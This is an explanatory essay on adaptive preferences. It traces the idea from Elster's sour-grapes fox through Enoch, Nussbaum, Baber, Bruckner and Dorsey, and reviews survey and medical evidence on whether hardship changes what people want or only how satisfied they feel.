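# Preferences shaped by the environment and whether they track a person's real interests

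## What does it mean for a preference to be shaped by the environment?

People form their preferences in particular places and among particular people, and they usually choose from a few realistic options. Much of economics and political theory nevertheless treats what a person wants as the best evidence of what is good for her, or even as what makes it good. That evidence looks weaker if she would have wanted something else in different surroundings. Philosophers call this the problem of adaptive preferences. The social theorist Jon Elster (1982) coined the term in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* and illustrated it with a fable in which a hungry fox sees some grapes, finds that he cannot reach them, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them.

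In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), the philosopher David Enoch gives two further cases. In the first, a teenager with some talent for both music and philosophy wants most of all to compose great music. In time she sees that she is nowhere near good enough. She could be a decent philosopher, so she takes that path and eventually prefers it to the others, including music. In the second, a young woman lives in a very conservative society where women often go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She does the same and prefers it that way.

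To prefer something is to want it more than an alternative. "She prefers philosophy" is incomplete because it doesn't say what she prefers philosophy to, and much of the confusion about preferences shaped by the environment comes from leaving out the alternative.

A person's subjective interests are what she wants, values or endorses. Her objective interests are what is good for her whether or not she wants it. The underfed woman's subjective interests include her husband getting a second helping, while enough food to stay healthy is an obvious candidate for an objective interest. Her real interests are whatever is actually good for her. Theories of well-being differ on whether her wants determine what that is, so "real" does not mean the same thing as "objective".

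An adaptive preference is one that has changed because an option is, or seems, unavailable, and not because the option became less desirable. Enoch says he used to love quinoa salad but is now indifferent to it. That is an ordinary change of taste, since the salad was still available to him.

### Narrow options and manipulation

The fox cannot reach the grapes and the composer lacks talent, and their wants change in response, without anyone setting out to change them. Elster argues that wanting a great many things one cannot have is very hard to bear, so the mind relieves the tension through a process the person is unaware of, much like the "reduction of cognitive dissonance" that the psychologist Leon Festinger described. Wants can also shift toward what is out of reach, as when someone prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. These preferences, which Elster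 calls counteradaptive, depend just as much on what is within reach.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. People who didn't want ice cream when they arrived want some by the interval, and they would probably say this is because ice cream is nice. The definition of an adaptive preference does not cover this case, because the management has added a want without closing any option, whereas the fox lost a want.

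In politics the two kinds of influence are harder to distinguish. Elster quotes Steven Lukes, a theorist of power, who suggested that the supreme exercise of power may be to get other people to have the desires one wants them to have. Elster was sceptical. He argued that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but that this benefit does not explain why the subjects are content. In his view, they adapt because they would find permanent frustration intolerable. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he also held that rulers can instil useful beliefs and values in their subjects only if they are not deliberately trying to. Veyne studied classical antiquity, which seems too narrow a basis for so general a claim, and advertisers regularly try to instil beliefs and values on purpose. Still, the argument shows that people's desires can serve the powerful even if nobody instilled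 them.

Both kinds of influence probably affect the underfed woman. She has few alternatives, and she grew up with norms about who eats first.

### Enoch's test

The label "adaptive" is easy to stick on any preference that looks regrettable. Enoch removes several sorts of case that do not deserve it.

Some preferences rest on a false belief. Enoch imagines a low-paid Walmart employee who thinks he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, although nobody in his family has ever gone to college and in all likelihood nobody will. He bases his political choices on that belief. His mistake matters, but he need not have adjusted his wants to his circumstances. The fox who turns away from grapes he can't reach because he thinks they are sour also has a false belief, so perhaps he too is merely misinformed. Enoch separates the two cases by looking at where the belief came from. The height of a vine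 is no evidence about the taste of its fruit, and at most gives the fox a reason to hope that the fruit is bad. The fox has therefore adapted his belief about the grapes, and his preference follows from that belief.

Elster drew this line differently. He held that adaptive preferences concern how a person evaluates her situation, while wishful thinking concerns how she perceives it. Someone who misses a promotion is misperceiving his situation if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, but his preference has changed if he tells himself that the top job is not worth having anyway. The fox of the French fable thinks ripe grapes are green, which makes him an awkward example of adaptive preferences, as Elster noticed. Enoch also says that the fox is not that good an example, though one can't really discuss the subject without him.

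Taking the best of what is left is not adaptation either. Suppose the teenager had always ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third. If composing is no longer possible and she chooses philosophy over law, her ranking hasn't changed. Likewise, a fox who leaves to find a duller meal but still thinks the grapes are sweet hasn't adapted his preferences. Enoch adds a medical example from the philosopher Peter Railton. People with permanent colostomy bags report more well-being than they had expected, and more than patients whose bags are temporary. Their feelings have adjusted, but they would still rather live without a bag.

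People may also give up a goal because of what pursuing it would involve. The fox may learn that he could get the grapes only by an exhausting and risky climb. The teenager may learn what a composer's life would do to her relationships. If they give up for these reasons, they are responding sensibly, given other things they already cared about. All else being equal, the fox still prefers having grapes to not having them, but he also wants to avoid exhaustion and injury.

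The remaining test is how the person would rank the lost option if it were available again with no added drawbacks. The teenager's preference for philosophy is adaptive only if she has persuaded herself that she would choose it even if she could have been a great composer, and did so because she couldn't become one.

The test concerns how she ranks the option while it is still out of reach, not what she would do if it returned. Elster thought adaptive preferences were typically reversible, so the return of the option might undo the adaptation. If a branch drops and the fox eats the grapes, he may have wanted them all along, or he may have talked himself out of wanting them and then back into it, and his eating them is consistent with both.

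Reversibility helps distinguish adaptation from learning. A farm labourer who moves to the city reluctantly may come to prefer it. On Elster's account, moving back to the country would reverse this preference if it came from habit and resignation, but would not by itself do so if it came from learning about city life. Elster admits that the sign is imperfect, because addiction can be irreversible too.

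### Why real cases are hard to classify

The storyteller can stipulate the answer for the fox and the composer, but the underfed woman's case is harder because it depends on what alternative she is comparing hunger with. If the alternative is to eat her share and lose her standing in the community, she may be taking the best option she has, or avoiding a cost. If she would still choose to go hungry in a society that divided food equally and attached no penalty to eating, the case for calling her preference adaptive is much stronger. Even then, the term fits a little loosely. Enoch finds it somewhat forced to describe an egalitarian order as an option that has become infeasible for her, and unlike the fox, who first wanted the grapes, she may never have wanted an equal share. It is also not clear that she has a preference in the everyday sense. It may be a value or a commitment to a principle,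 so Enoch extends his account to adaptive values, choices and consent.

Enoch's longest example comes from John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill discussed the demand, then common in Britain, that the Mormons be forced to give up polygamy. He detested polygamy and thought it entrenched the subjection of women. But he opposed intervention as long as anyone dissatisfied could leave freely, partly because he thought the women entered these marriages as voluntarily as other women entered theirs. Enoch objects that Mill treats the women's consent as settling the matter, without examining the conditions that formed it. He allows that Mill can be read more charitably, perhaps as hinting that ordinary Victorian marriage was not much better.

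A woman about to become a man's third wife may prefer this to staying single among the Mormons, which could be perfectly rational and involve no adaptation. She may prefer it to leaving because she would lose so much by leaving. Her preference may instead rest on false beliefs that have nothing to do with the options available to her. Or she may prefer it to an equal marriage in a more equal society, even supposing she could have one, and in this last case "adaptive" begins to seem like the right word. Mill's explanation mixes two of these possibilities. He wrote that women would understandably prefer being one of several wives to "not being a wife at all", which describes their limited options. But he also wrote that custom taught them "to think marriage the one thing needful", which is a claim about how they came to see those options.

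The woman marries in every one of these stories, so an observer sees the same choice each time. The stories differ in a comparison she may never have put into words and in a history she may not know herself. Elster points out more generally that nobody can tell from a preference alone whether adaptation produced it. Enoch adds that finding out might require a kind of inquiry into her life that nobody ought to conduct. A mistake could also harm her, because if polygamy really is the best option open to her, a ban that changes nothing else takes that option away.

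### From sour grapes to oppression

Elster used foxes, labourers and disappointed employees as examples of a psychological mechanism. Enoch remarks that oppression cases are now central to how the term is used, and that it is not clear whether Elster's original idea applies to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes adaptive preference formation as the unconscious accommodation of choices and preferences to oppressive social conditions. This definition keeps Elster's psychological mechanism but requires the conditions to be oppressive, which would leave out the composer. Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes on women and development, departs further from Elster. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she considers such preferences faulty because they fail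 to lead to flourishing lives, and she does not want the label to cast doubt on the autonomy of the people who hold them.

The choice of definition changes which cases count. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* opens with a mother who agrees to the marriage of her ten-year-old daughter. She knows that child marriage is harmful and does not think the marriage is good, but she cannot feed the girl, and a husband with money can. Many development practitioners and philosophers would call this an adaptive preference because it arises under oppression and seems to perpetuate it. It is not one by Enoch's test, because, as far as the description shows, the mother would refuse the match if she had enough food for the girl. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* also disputes the usual classification. The philosopher Jessica Begon argues that an ambiguity between two uses of the term underlies a common complaint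 about it. The complaint is that calling people's preferences adaptive impugns their rationality and further excludes groups that are already marginalized. The stricter sense has the advantage of leaving open the disputed question of whether the preference is bad for the person.

People can also adjust to their circumstances deliberately, which Elster called character planning. A person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to reshape her wants to fit what she can have. Stoics and Buddhists recommended it. The employee who missed his promotion does this if he rearranges his life to enjoy the leisure that a lesser job allows. Elster thought that people who adapt without meaning to usually come to think less of what they can't have, and often adjust too far, becoming meeker than their situation requires. People who plan their character try instead to increase the appeal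 of what they can have. For example, a man in an imperfect marriage might cultivate his wife's good points rather than dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down.

Elster called only the unconscious process "adaptive" and thought the deliberate one was better for autonomy, meaning governing one's life by one's own values. Enoch thinks this is partly true but oversimplified. On his account, the composer's change in preference can count as adaptive whether or not she made it consciously.

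Elster was interested in such preferences because of a puzzle about welfare, which he set out again in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, then keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks them sour. But he thinks them sour only because he cannot have them, and it seems perverse to justify his exclusion by a preference that the exclusion produced. Enoch points out, however, that the composer may have a much better life for having come to prefer philosophy, and that some people under oppression may survive by convincing themselves that they want the best of their bad options. Knowing that a preference is adaptive therefore does not settle whether it is a reliable guide to what is good for the person who has it, and the ice cream in the cinema shows that preferences with other origins raise the same doubt.

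## Do hardship and narrow options really change what people want?

Researchers studying whether hardship changes what people want have asked three kinds of question. Some ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Some ask people to describe their own condition, such as their health. A few ask what people would give up to have something else. Only the last kind is about a preference, but much of the evidence that writers cite for adaptive preferences comes from the first two.

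### Widows and widowers after the Bengal famine

The best-known case is a health survey discussed by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did. Widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal, and Sen read their answers as a sign that they had come to accept deprivation as normal.

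But the interviewers had asked about the widows' health, not about what the widows wanted. A widow who wrongly thinks her health is fine may value good health as much as any widower does. In that case she resembles Enoch's misinformed Walmart employee. She may instead have a modest idea of what "fine" means. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes research in which older people understood "perfect health" differently from young people, and so reported a smaller decline in their own health than they otherwise would have. Or she may know that she is ill and see no point in telling an interviewer.

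Later Indian surveys suggest that how often people report illness depends on more than how ill they are. People in Kerala and Tamil Nadu report ailments much more often than the national average, and people in Bihar, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh report them far less often. Yet Kerala is one of the healthiest states in India and Bihar one of the poorest. Schooling and contact with doctors probably explain part of the difference, since both make people more likely to recognise a symptom as an illness. The gap between widows and widowers was also reversed in the 2004 National Sample Survey, in which older widows reported 13% more illness than older widowers. The Singur survey and the 2004 survey used different questions and covered different populations, so they don't establish a trend, but whatever kept the widows of Singur from reporting illness was not a fixed feature of widowhood in India.

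### Do people get used to being poor?

If hardship lowers people's standards, their satisfaction should recover as the hardship goes on. Researchers can check this with household panels, which interview the same people year after year.

Ten years of the British Household Panel Survey make it possible to compare people who have the same income but reached it by different routes. Over the longer periods, people whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied with their finances than people on the same income whose incomes had stayed level, but people whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied than the level group. These comparisons allow for changes in family size and disability, and for fixed differences in how people use the satisfaction scale. If everyone judged their income by what they used to have, the people whose incomes had risen would have been more satisfied than the level group.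 Instead, people seem to get used to gains more than to losses.

People whose incomes had risen since the previous year were also less satisfied than people whose incomes were steady, which is surprising whether or not people adapt. Perhaps some of them were working longer hours or had just changed jobs. Income is a poor stand-in for what makes people satisfied with their finances.

Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, studied poverty using data on almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People were less satisfied with their lives when they were poor, and even less satisfied when their poverty was deeper. Their satisfaction showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor. Some reasons for falling into poverty might be easier to adapt to than others, but Clark and colleagues could not find any that explained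 the overall lack of adaptation.

*People do not adapt* uses German data from 1984 to 2015 and British data from 1996 to 2017 to estimate the effects of present and past income on life satisfaction at the same time. If people got used to a pay rise, its initial boost to life satisfaction would be gradually cancelled out by negative effects in later years. The paper finds no evidence of this kind of adaptation, which contradicts much of the earlier literature. It also doesn't find that people get used to changes in what comparable people earn. Its findings conflict with the older British results on gains, so whether people get used to gains looks unsettled. The British and German results on losses mostly agree.

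This counts against the idea that poor people become content with poverty, at least for people in rich countries who became poor as adults. It has much less bearing on Singur, because a panel shows adaptation by comparing a person's answers with her earlier ones, and a woman who has been deprived since childhood was never interviewed in better times. If she lowered her expectations at eight, the survey would show steady satisfaction, with no answers from before the change to compare it with.

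### Patients who feel fine and still want a cure

The clearest evidence comes from medicine, because researchers have asked patients with the same condition both how they feel and what they would prefer. A colostomy is an opening that surgeons make in the abdomen so that waste passes into a bag. People who have one report moods similar to those of people who don't. Loewenstein and Ubel, an economist and a physician, write that their research group asked colostomy patients to imagine they had ten years to live, and asked how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function.

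In a time trade-off, researchers asked colostomy patients how much of a remaining 120 months of life they would give up to live without the colostomy. A patient who had come to see life with the bag as no worse would give up nothing. The median answer was 18 months, so the median patient thought 102 months without a colostomy was as good as 120 months with one. Kidney patients on dialysis also report fairly normal moods, but in earlier research many said they would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

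Loewenstein and Ubel report several attempts to find out whether the patients are really unhappy and hiding it. In a telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease, the callers told half of them that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and told the rest only that university researchers were asking local people about life satisfaction. The second group didn't know that the callers knew about their illness, and they reported the same satisfaction as the first. In another study, dialysis patients and healthy people spent a week carrying handheld computers that beeped at random moments and asked about their mood. The two groups' moods differed only slightly.

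Patients might also use the rating scale differently, calling a life "80 out of 100" that a healthy person would call 60. To test this, the researchers asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The two groups rated these similarly. But patients rated their own illness as less bad than non-patients did, and also ranked it as less severe relative to the other circumstances, which a shift in the whole scale could not produce. This is good evidence that different use of the scale doesn't explain the gap, though it doesn't fully rule it out. *It must be awful for them* reports that raters' own health influences how they distinguish between milder and more severe conditions, which makes it harder to treat anyone's ratings as neutral.

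So the patients' feelings seem to have adapted, while their preference for health remains. Healthy people show a similar split when they imagine being ill. In one experiment that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, people considered whether their feelings about good and bad events in their own past had faded. They then gave higher ratings to the quality of life of someone with paraplegia or an amputated leg. A follow-up asked how many years of life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid four health conditions. The exercise made no significant difference to either answer, so people could accept that they would be reasonably happy in a wheelchair and still be just as unwilling to end up in one.

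Loewenstein and Ubel think this is because people care about things that a measure of mood leaves out, including what they are able to do. Someone can adjust emotionally to having few opportunities and still wish for more. On this view, a patient who wants her kidneys back may want to travel or to stop arranging her week around dialysis, and her wish doesn't rest on a mistake about how happy she would be.

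A smaller study suggests that people adapt better when the lost option is gone for good. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, which was permanent for 30 of them and potentially reversible for 41. On a seven-point scale, average life satisfaction in the permanent group rose from 4.06 one week after patients left hospital to 4.52 at six months. In the reversible group it fell from 4.44 to 3.95, although a fall of that size could have been due to chance. The gap was wider when patients rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, with the permanent group rising from 5.57 to 6.89 and the reversible group slipping from 5.80 to 5.29. Both groups found their symptoms more bothersome over time, to about the same extent, so the permanent group was not simply having an easier time physically.

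Only 45 patients returned the last survey, and the researchers left out the scores of patients who had already had their operations reversed. The reversible group at six months therefore included only people still waiting for a reversal, some of whom may have been waiting because something had gone wrong. However, Smith and colleagues found no difference in initial satisfaction between the patients who dropped out and those who stayed.

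If the result holds, it supports Elster's view that people adapt to escape frustration, since patients with no prospect of a cure adjusted while those with some hope did not. The patients with permanent colostomies may have been happier because they had stopped waiting for a cure, but there is no reason to think they would have turned one down. Almost nobody would choose a permanent colostomy over a temporary one.

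### Why satisfaction is the wrong measure

Satisfaction ratings measure how people feel about the life they have, whereas a preference ranks that life against another one. The colostomy patients rate their lives quite highly but still rank them below life without the bag, so a high score is no evidence that someone has stopped wanting what she lost. A low score is also no evidence that someone still wants something, since a man who has been poor for years may be miserable and may also no longer want the job he once hoped to get.

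In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. A survey that finds deprived people contented doesn't show that they have such preferences. They may be contented and still want something better, in which case their preferences are a better guide than their contentment. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that a government that went by happiness alone might treat an increase in paraplegia as harmless, even though the people affected would give up a great deal to walk again.

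### Experiments on choice

Psychologists have tried to observe preferences changing. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women students to rate a set of household products, including a toaster and a portable radio. He then let each of them choose one of two products as a gift, and asked them to rate everything again. On average they now liked the chosen product more and the rejected one less, especially if they had first rated the two similarly. Brehm explained this by cognitive dissonance. Having turned down something good is unpleasant, so people come to think it less good. Elster later compared this discomfort with sour grapes.

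For half a century many psychologists treated this as a reliable finding. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued that the method would produce it even if nobody's preferences had changed. People's ratings are rough, and a choice gives extra information about what they liked all along. Suppose a student rates the toaster and the radio at 5 each, but her true liking is 5.5 for the radio and 4.5 for the toaster. She will probably choose the radio. If her second ratings match her true liking, the radio goes up by half a point and the toaster goes down by the same amount. A student with the opposite leaning will probably choose the toaster, and her ratings will move apart too. On average, the two students' ratings rise for the product they chose and fall for the one they rejected, although neither student has changed her mind.

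Researchers have since found ways around the problem. One is to have a second group rate the products twice before choosing. Their ratings will drift apart for the statistical reason alone, so only the extra drift among people who chose after the first rating and before the second can count as an effect of choosing. Another is to hide the options, so that participants' choices reveal nothing about their tastes. Experiments with these controls have generally still found a modest shift.

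These experiments come closer to measuring preferences than the satisfaction surveys do, because participants evaluate the options themselves. But the students' situation differs from the fox's. They gave up the toaster by choosing the radio, but the fox had no choice, and a person can want to justify her own decision without feeling any need to justify bad luck. The stakes are also tiny. People who come to value a toaster slightly less may or may not come to value an education or a fair share of food less, since they would have far stronger reasons to go on wanting those.

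### What happens when the option comes back

In a better test, researchers would first ask people to rank an option they can have. They would then withdraw it from half of them at random and ask everyone to rank it again as if it were available at no extra cost. They would also ask what people now believe about the option, since the fox changed its mind because it believed the grapes were sour. Finally, they would restore the option and see who took it. The second ranking is needed because, as with the fox and the dropped branch, the final choice alone would not show whether anyone had stopped wanting the option. Experiments on digital platforms can come fairly close to this design, but nobody could ethically run it with hunger or illness.

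It is therefore hard to say how common adaptive preferences are. The large surveys measure satisfaction, and the research on preferences consists mostly of small experiments and hypothetical questions put to patients. Even feelings do not always adapt, as the German figures on poverty show. Patients usually rate life with their own condition as less bad than outsiders do, both in terms of mood and in trade-offs such as giving up years of life, so the colostomy patients' 18 months may understate how much they would have offered before they fell ill. But Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people in pain rated pain as worse than people without it did. The researchers had expected this because they thought outsiders underestimate a condition they can't see.

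When patients are less averse to a condition than the public is, they may have adapted to it, or they may just know more about it. Elster distinguished the two by whether the preference reverses when the old option returns. Something like this comparison exists for colostomies, because surgeons can sometimes reverse them.

*Misremembering colostomies?* reports a survey of 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had regained normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public. Former patients rated life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did on the same time trade-off measure, and their ratings were close to those of people who had never had one. Former patients also knew what a colostomy was like, so they should have agreed with current patients if that knowledge were the only reason current patients were more accepting. Taken at face value, the result suggests that living with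 a colostomy somewhat weakens the preference for health, and that regaining normal function restores it.

The researchers favour a different explanation. They think former patients may have forgotten how they felt and filled the gap with a theory about how bad a colostomy must have been. Patients who disliked the bag most may also have been keener to have the operation reversed, although anatomy largely decides who can have a reversible colostomy. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it compares different people at a single point in time. Following the same patients through the reversal would help. If a patient offered six months of life for a cure while she had the bag, but said after the reversal that she would have offered two years, researchers could check her memory of her mood against what she had reported at the time.

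## Is what a person wants the measure of what is good for her?

If a colostomy patient would give up 18 months of life to be rid of the bag, most people would conclude that a cure would be good for her. Her preference might be evidence for that conclusion, as a high temperature is evidence of an infection. Or it might be what makes the cure good for her, in which case a cure would not benefit a patient who didn't mind the bag. Preference-satisfaction theories of well-being take the second view. Adaptation is a problem for anyone who treats preferences as evidence, because adapted preferences can be misleading evidence. It is a bigger problem for preference-satisfaction theories, because they recognize no separate fact about what is good for a person that could show an adapted preference to be mistaken.

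### Why preferences might settle the matter

In its simplest form, the theory is that a person who prefers one thing to another is better off getting the thing she prefers. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, points out that this is a theory of what is better for someone, not of when her life is going well. She imagines a woman who stays with a violent husband because she has good reason to think she would otherwise be homeless, and who would rather be beaten than beg in the street. This woman is badly off, and the theory implies only that she would be worse off homeless. People prefer almost any situation, however bad, to some other one, so satisfying a preference isn't enough to make a life good.

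The theory makes each person the final authority on what is good for her. Reasonable people disagree about whether scholarship, family or sailing is the best way to spend one's time, and someone who accepts the theory doesn't have to decide who is right. She can also explain why a season ticket to the opera is worth a lot to one person and nothing to his neighbour.

A deeper reason to measure a person's good by what she wants is that her good should motivate her to some degree, at least when she is thinking clearly and knows the facts. Peter Railton, whose colostomy example Enoch borrowed, thought that a person would be alienated from her own good if it could leave her unmoved even then. A preference-satisfaction theory rules this out, since on that theory something is good for her only if it satisfies a desire she has. Anyone who thinks her good depends on something other than her desires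 has to explain why she should care about it.

Defenders of the theory usually leave some preferences out. In an example of Derek Parfit's, someone meets a sick stranger on a train and hopes that he recovers. If he recovers and she never hears of it, her own life seems no better, so many versions count only preferences about one's own life. Many versions also replace a person's preferences with those she would have if she were calm and well informed.

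### Nussbaum's objection

Jayamma carries bricks at a kiln in India. The kiln pays women less than men for heavier work and never promotes them, and her family also shares its income unequally. Nussbaum, who told her story in *Women and Human Development* (2000), wrote that Jayamma did not complain or protest and "didn't waste time yearning for another way". Nussbaum thought she seemed to lack even the sense that anyone was wronging her.

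One can set out the objection as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, equal pay would make Jayamma better off only if she prefers equal pay to what she has.
2. Jayamma does not prefer equal pay to what she has, because she has adjusted her wants to circumstances in which she could never get it.
3. Equal pay would make Jayamma better off.
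4. Therefore, well-being is not the satisfaction of preferences.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of preferences has to reject at least one of them. Nussbaum also has a political worry about governments that go by people's preferences. In Andhra Pradesh she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. If the women had truly preferred life as it was, a government that went by their preferences would have had no reason to run the programme, which left them more discontented.

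The alternative is an objective-list theory, on which certain things, typically including health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Nussbaum lists what she calls central human capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be certain things. They include being able to live to a normal age, to play, and to live in relation to animals and plants. She accepts that many women have not wanted some of these for themselves, and that some still do not pursue them. She reduces the conflict with their wishes by asking governments to secure the opportunities and let each person decide whether to use them. Such a government would make sure Jayamma could eat properly while leaving her free to fast.

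Nussbaum offers the list as a basis for deciding the minimum every citizen is owed, so it is narrower than a full theory of well-being. But her objection needs some standard of this kind, because the third premise is a claim about what would benefit Jayamma regardless of what she wants.

### Did Jayamma prefer her low pay?

Baber rejects the second premise. She thinks Nussbaum has mistaken the absence of yearning for the absence of a preference. On Baber's account a preference is a disposition to choose: a person prefers one option to another if she would choose it after proper deliberation and with all the relevant information. She need not crave it, or feel anything about it. Baber gives Jayamma's ranking, from best to worst, as follows:

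- a better job, without outrage or frustration
- her present job, without outrage or frustration
- her present job, with outrage and frustration

Jayamma has seen what happens to other women in her position and has sensibly concluded that she won't get a better job. Anger would only move her from the middle of this ranking to the bottom, so she stays calm. But she would take the better job if someone offered it, so equal pay would satisfy a preference she already has.

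Baber reads another of Nussbaum's cases in the same way. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, because she thought she would have nowhere to live if she left. Her family, contrary to custom, turned out to be willing to take her back, and she left him. She had never wanted to be beaten, but she had wanted food and shelter more than she wanted to avoid the beatings, and she believed, wrongly but with good reason, that she had to choose.

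This account also explains why getting rid of a want is usually a poor substitute for satisfying it. Baber has trained herself out of craving bread and cheese. If well-being were just having no unsatisfied cravings, she would be as well off now as if she could eat cheese without gaining weight. But she would still choose the cheese if it had no effect on her weight, so by her own ranking a low-calorie Stilton would improve her life. Someone who identifies well-being with the satisfaction of felt desires can't explain this so easily, and might even have to recommend getting rid of a desire whenever that takes less effort than satisfying it.

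The colostomy and dialysis patients, who feel fine and still want a cure, support the distinction Baber relies on. The mother in *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* is also making the best of terrible options. It is harder to say whether Jayamma belongs with them. Baber complains that Nussbaum never discussed rights or personhood with the women she wrote about, but Baber hasn't asked Jayamma what she would choose either. She infers Jayamma's choice from her behaviour, which makes sense if she wants more.

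Baber's argument also depends partly on her definition of preference. Elster thought the fox stopped wanting the grapes and might start again if they came within reach. Baber holds that he preferred them throughout, since he was always disposed to jump for them if he could get them. On her definition, a fox who had talked himself out of wanting the grapes and a fox who was hiding his disappointment have the same preference, provided both would jump. This makes adaptive preferences rarer, but it also weakens one of the theory's attractions, which is that it was supposed to respect a person's own point of view. Baber says that a student may prefer Sanskrit to Spanish without ever having heard of Sanskrit, and a preference like that is somewhat removed from the student's point of view.

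Surveys about domestic violence are a harder test because the women surveyed seem to endorse their own mistreatment. In 19 countries, at least a third of women agreed that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. Baber suspects that many of them were reporting what the local code permits, especially if they had never come across another code. She notes that agreement among women fell from 44% to 21% in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39% to 10% in Benin over a similar period. The best predictors of rejecting the practice were secondary education and household wealth. She takes this as a sign that the women had lacked information about how other people live, but the figures would look the same if schooling had changed their values. The surveys also didn't measure what the women would prefer, and a woman might think a beating justified but still much rather live where nobody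 thought so.

Information may also be the wrong remedy for some people. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* argues that when people's outlook is limited by what they have known, their difficulty goes well beyond missing facts. Jayamma could learn what a forewoman earns and still be unable to picture herself as one. If the theorist then discounts her lack of interest in the job, it is hard to see how he still gives her own evaluative perspective the final authority.

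### People who would refuse the better option

Baber accepts that preferences sometimes do change. Her example is the Stockholm bank robbery of 1973, in which two criminals held several employees in the vault. The employees became attached to their captors, rejected help from officials and later defended the two men. One employee, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by phone to let her leave with the robbers. Baber contrasts the hostages with Vasanti and the women of Andhra Pradesh, who took better options once they believed those options were real. Even this example is open to doubt, since Ehnmark may have thought she would be safer in a getaway car than in a vault that the police might storm.

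Jayamma would be a clearer case if she turned down equal pay because she thought men ought to earn more, while knowing that the offer was genuine and that nobody would punish her for accepting. Baber might first ask how much Jayamma knew about places where people think otherwise. If Jayamma knew a lot and still refused, Baber could no longer reject the second premise. She would have to reject the third and hold that equal pay would not in itself make Jayamma better off. Baber seems willing to do this, since she has argued elsewhere that people who acquire a taste for bad conditions are typically better off getting what they have come to prefer.

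The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends such people more directly. He considers preferences that a person brings into line with her feasible options, whether by thinking less of what she can't have or more of what she can. He argues that many of the preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth acting on. His test is whether the person endorses the preference when she reflects on it. The failed composer who now loves philosophy would surely pass, and it would be strange to advise her to go on wishing for a career she can't have. Bruckner's view would support rejecting the third premise if Jayamma reflected on her refusal and stood by it, but not if she was dismayed by it.

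Bruckner concedes that reflective endorsement needs more work. People can endorse irrational preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, but requiring them to know everything relevant about every alternative would be too strict. His conclusion is also weaker than the one a preference-satisfaction theorist needs. He mainly defends the rationality of acting on an adapted preference, and it can be rational for someone to pursue what she wants while her life goes badly. Some philosophers would say that a person who aims extremely low has wasted her life, even if she achieves everything she attempts. Bruckner resists that verdict, but showing that her preferences are rational doesn't refute it.

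Dale Dorsey, who also thinks that a person's good depends on her own attitudes, has called adaptive preferences a red herring. In his view, we can't tell whether satisfying a preference is good for a person just from the fact that it is adaptive. Suppose that two women refuse equal pay for the same reason. One came to accept low pay because she could get nothing better. The other grew up rich, with every career open to her, until a preacher converted her to the same view. If equal pay would benefit the woman who adapted, it would presumably benefit the convert too. How each woman came to her preference seems to make no difference, and Nussbaum's argument works just as well without everything after "because" in the second premise.

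The old objection that people can want things that are bad for them remains. Dorsey's point does not defeat it, since it leaves all three premises intact in their shortened form, and a preference theorist still has to say whether the woman who refuses the money would be better off with it. But Dorsey's point does mean that adaptation can't show that she would be. The origin of a preference may still matter to anyone who uses preferences as evidence. For example, the fox's low opinion of the grapes is weaker evidence of their quality than the opinion of a fox who has tried some.

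### Counting the attitudes people actually have

Preference-satisfaction theories belong to a wider family called subjectivism, on which something is good for a person to the extent that she has a favourable attitude toward it, such as wanting, valuing or liking it. Many subjectivists discount attitudes that a person has adapted to oppression and substitute those she would have under better conditions, for instance if she were autonomous. Lemaire (2020) argues in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* that this substitution, known as idealising, is a mistake. He thinks subjectivists can work with the attitudes people actually have and still explain why there is more to a person's well-being than fulfilling her adapted attitudes. He concludes that adaptive preferences are a reason to avoid idealising.

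For Jayamma, this means rejecting the first premise, because her adapted preference about pay would not alone determine whether more pay was good for her. She may think it proper for men to earn more and also want a rest from carrying bricks, medicine when she is ill and some money that nobody else controls. Equal pay would help with all of these. A subjectivist can add that if Jayamma came to care about more things, and got them, her life could contain more that was good for her than it does now.

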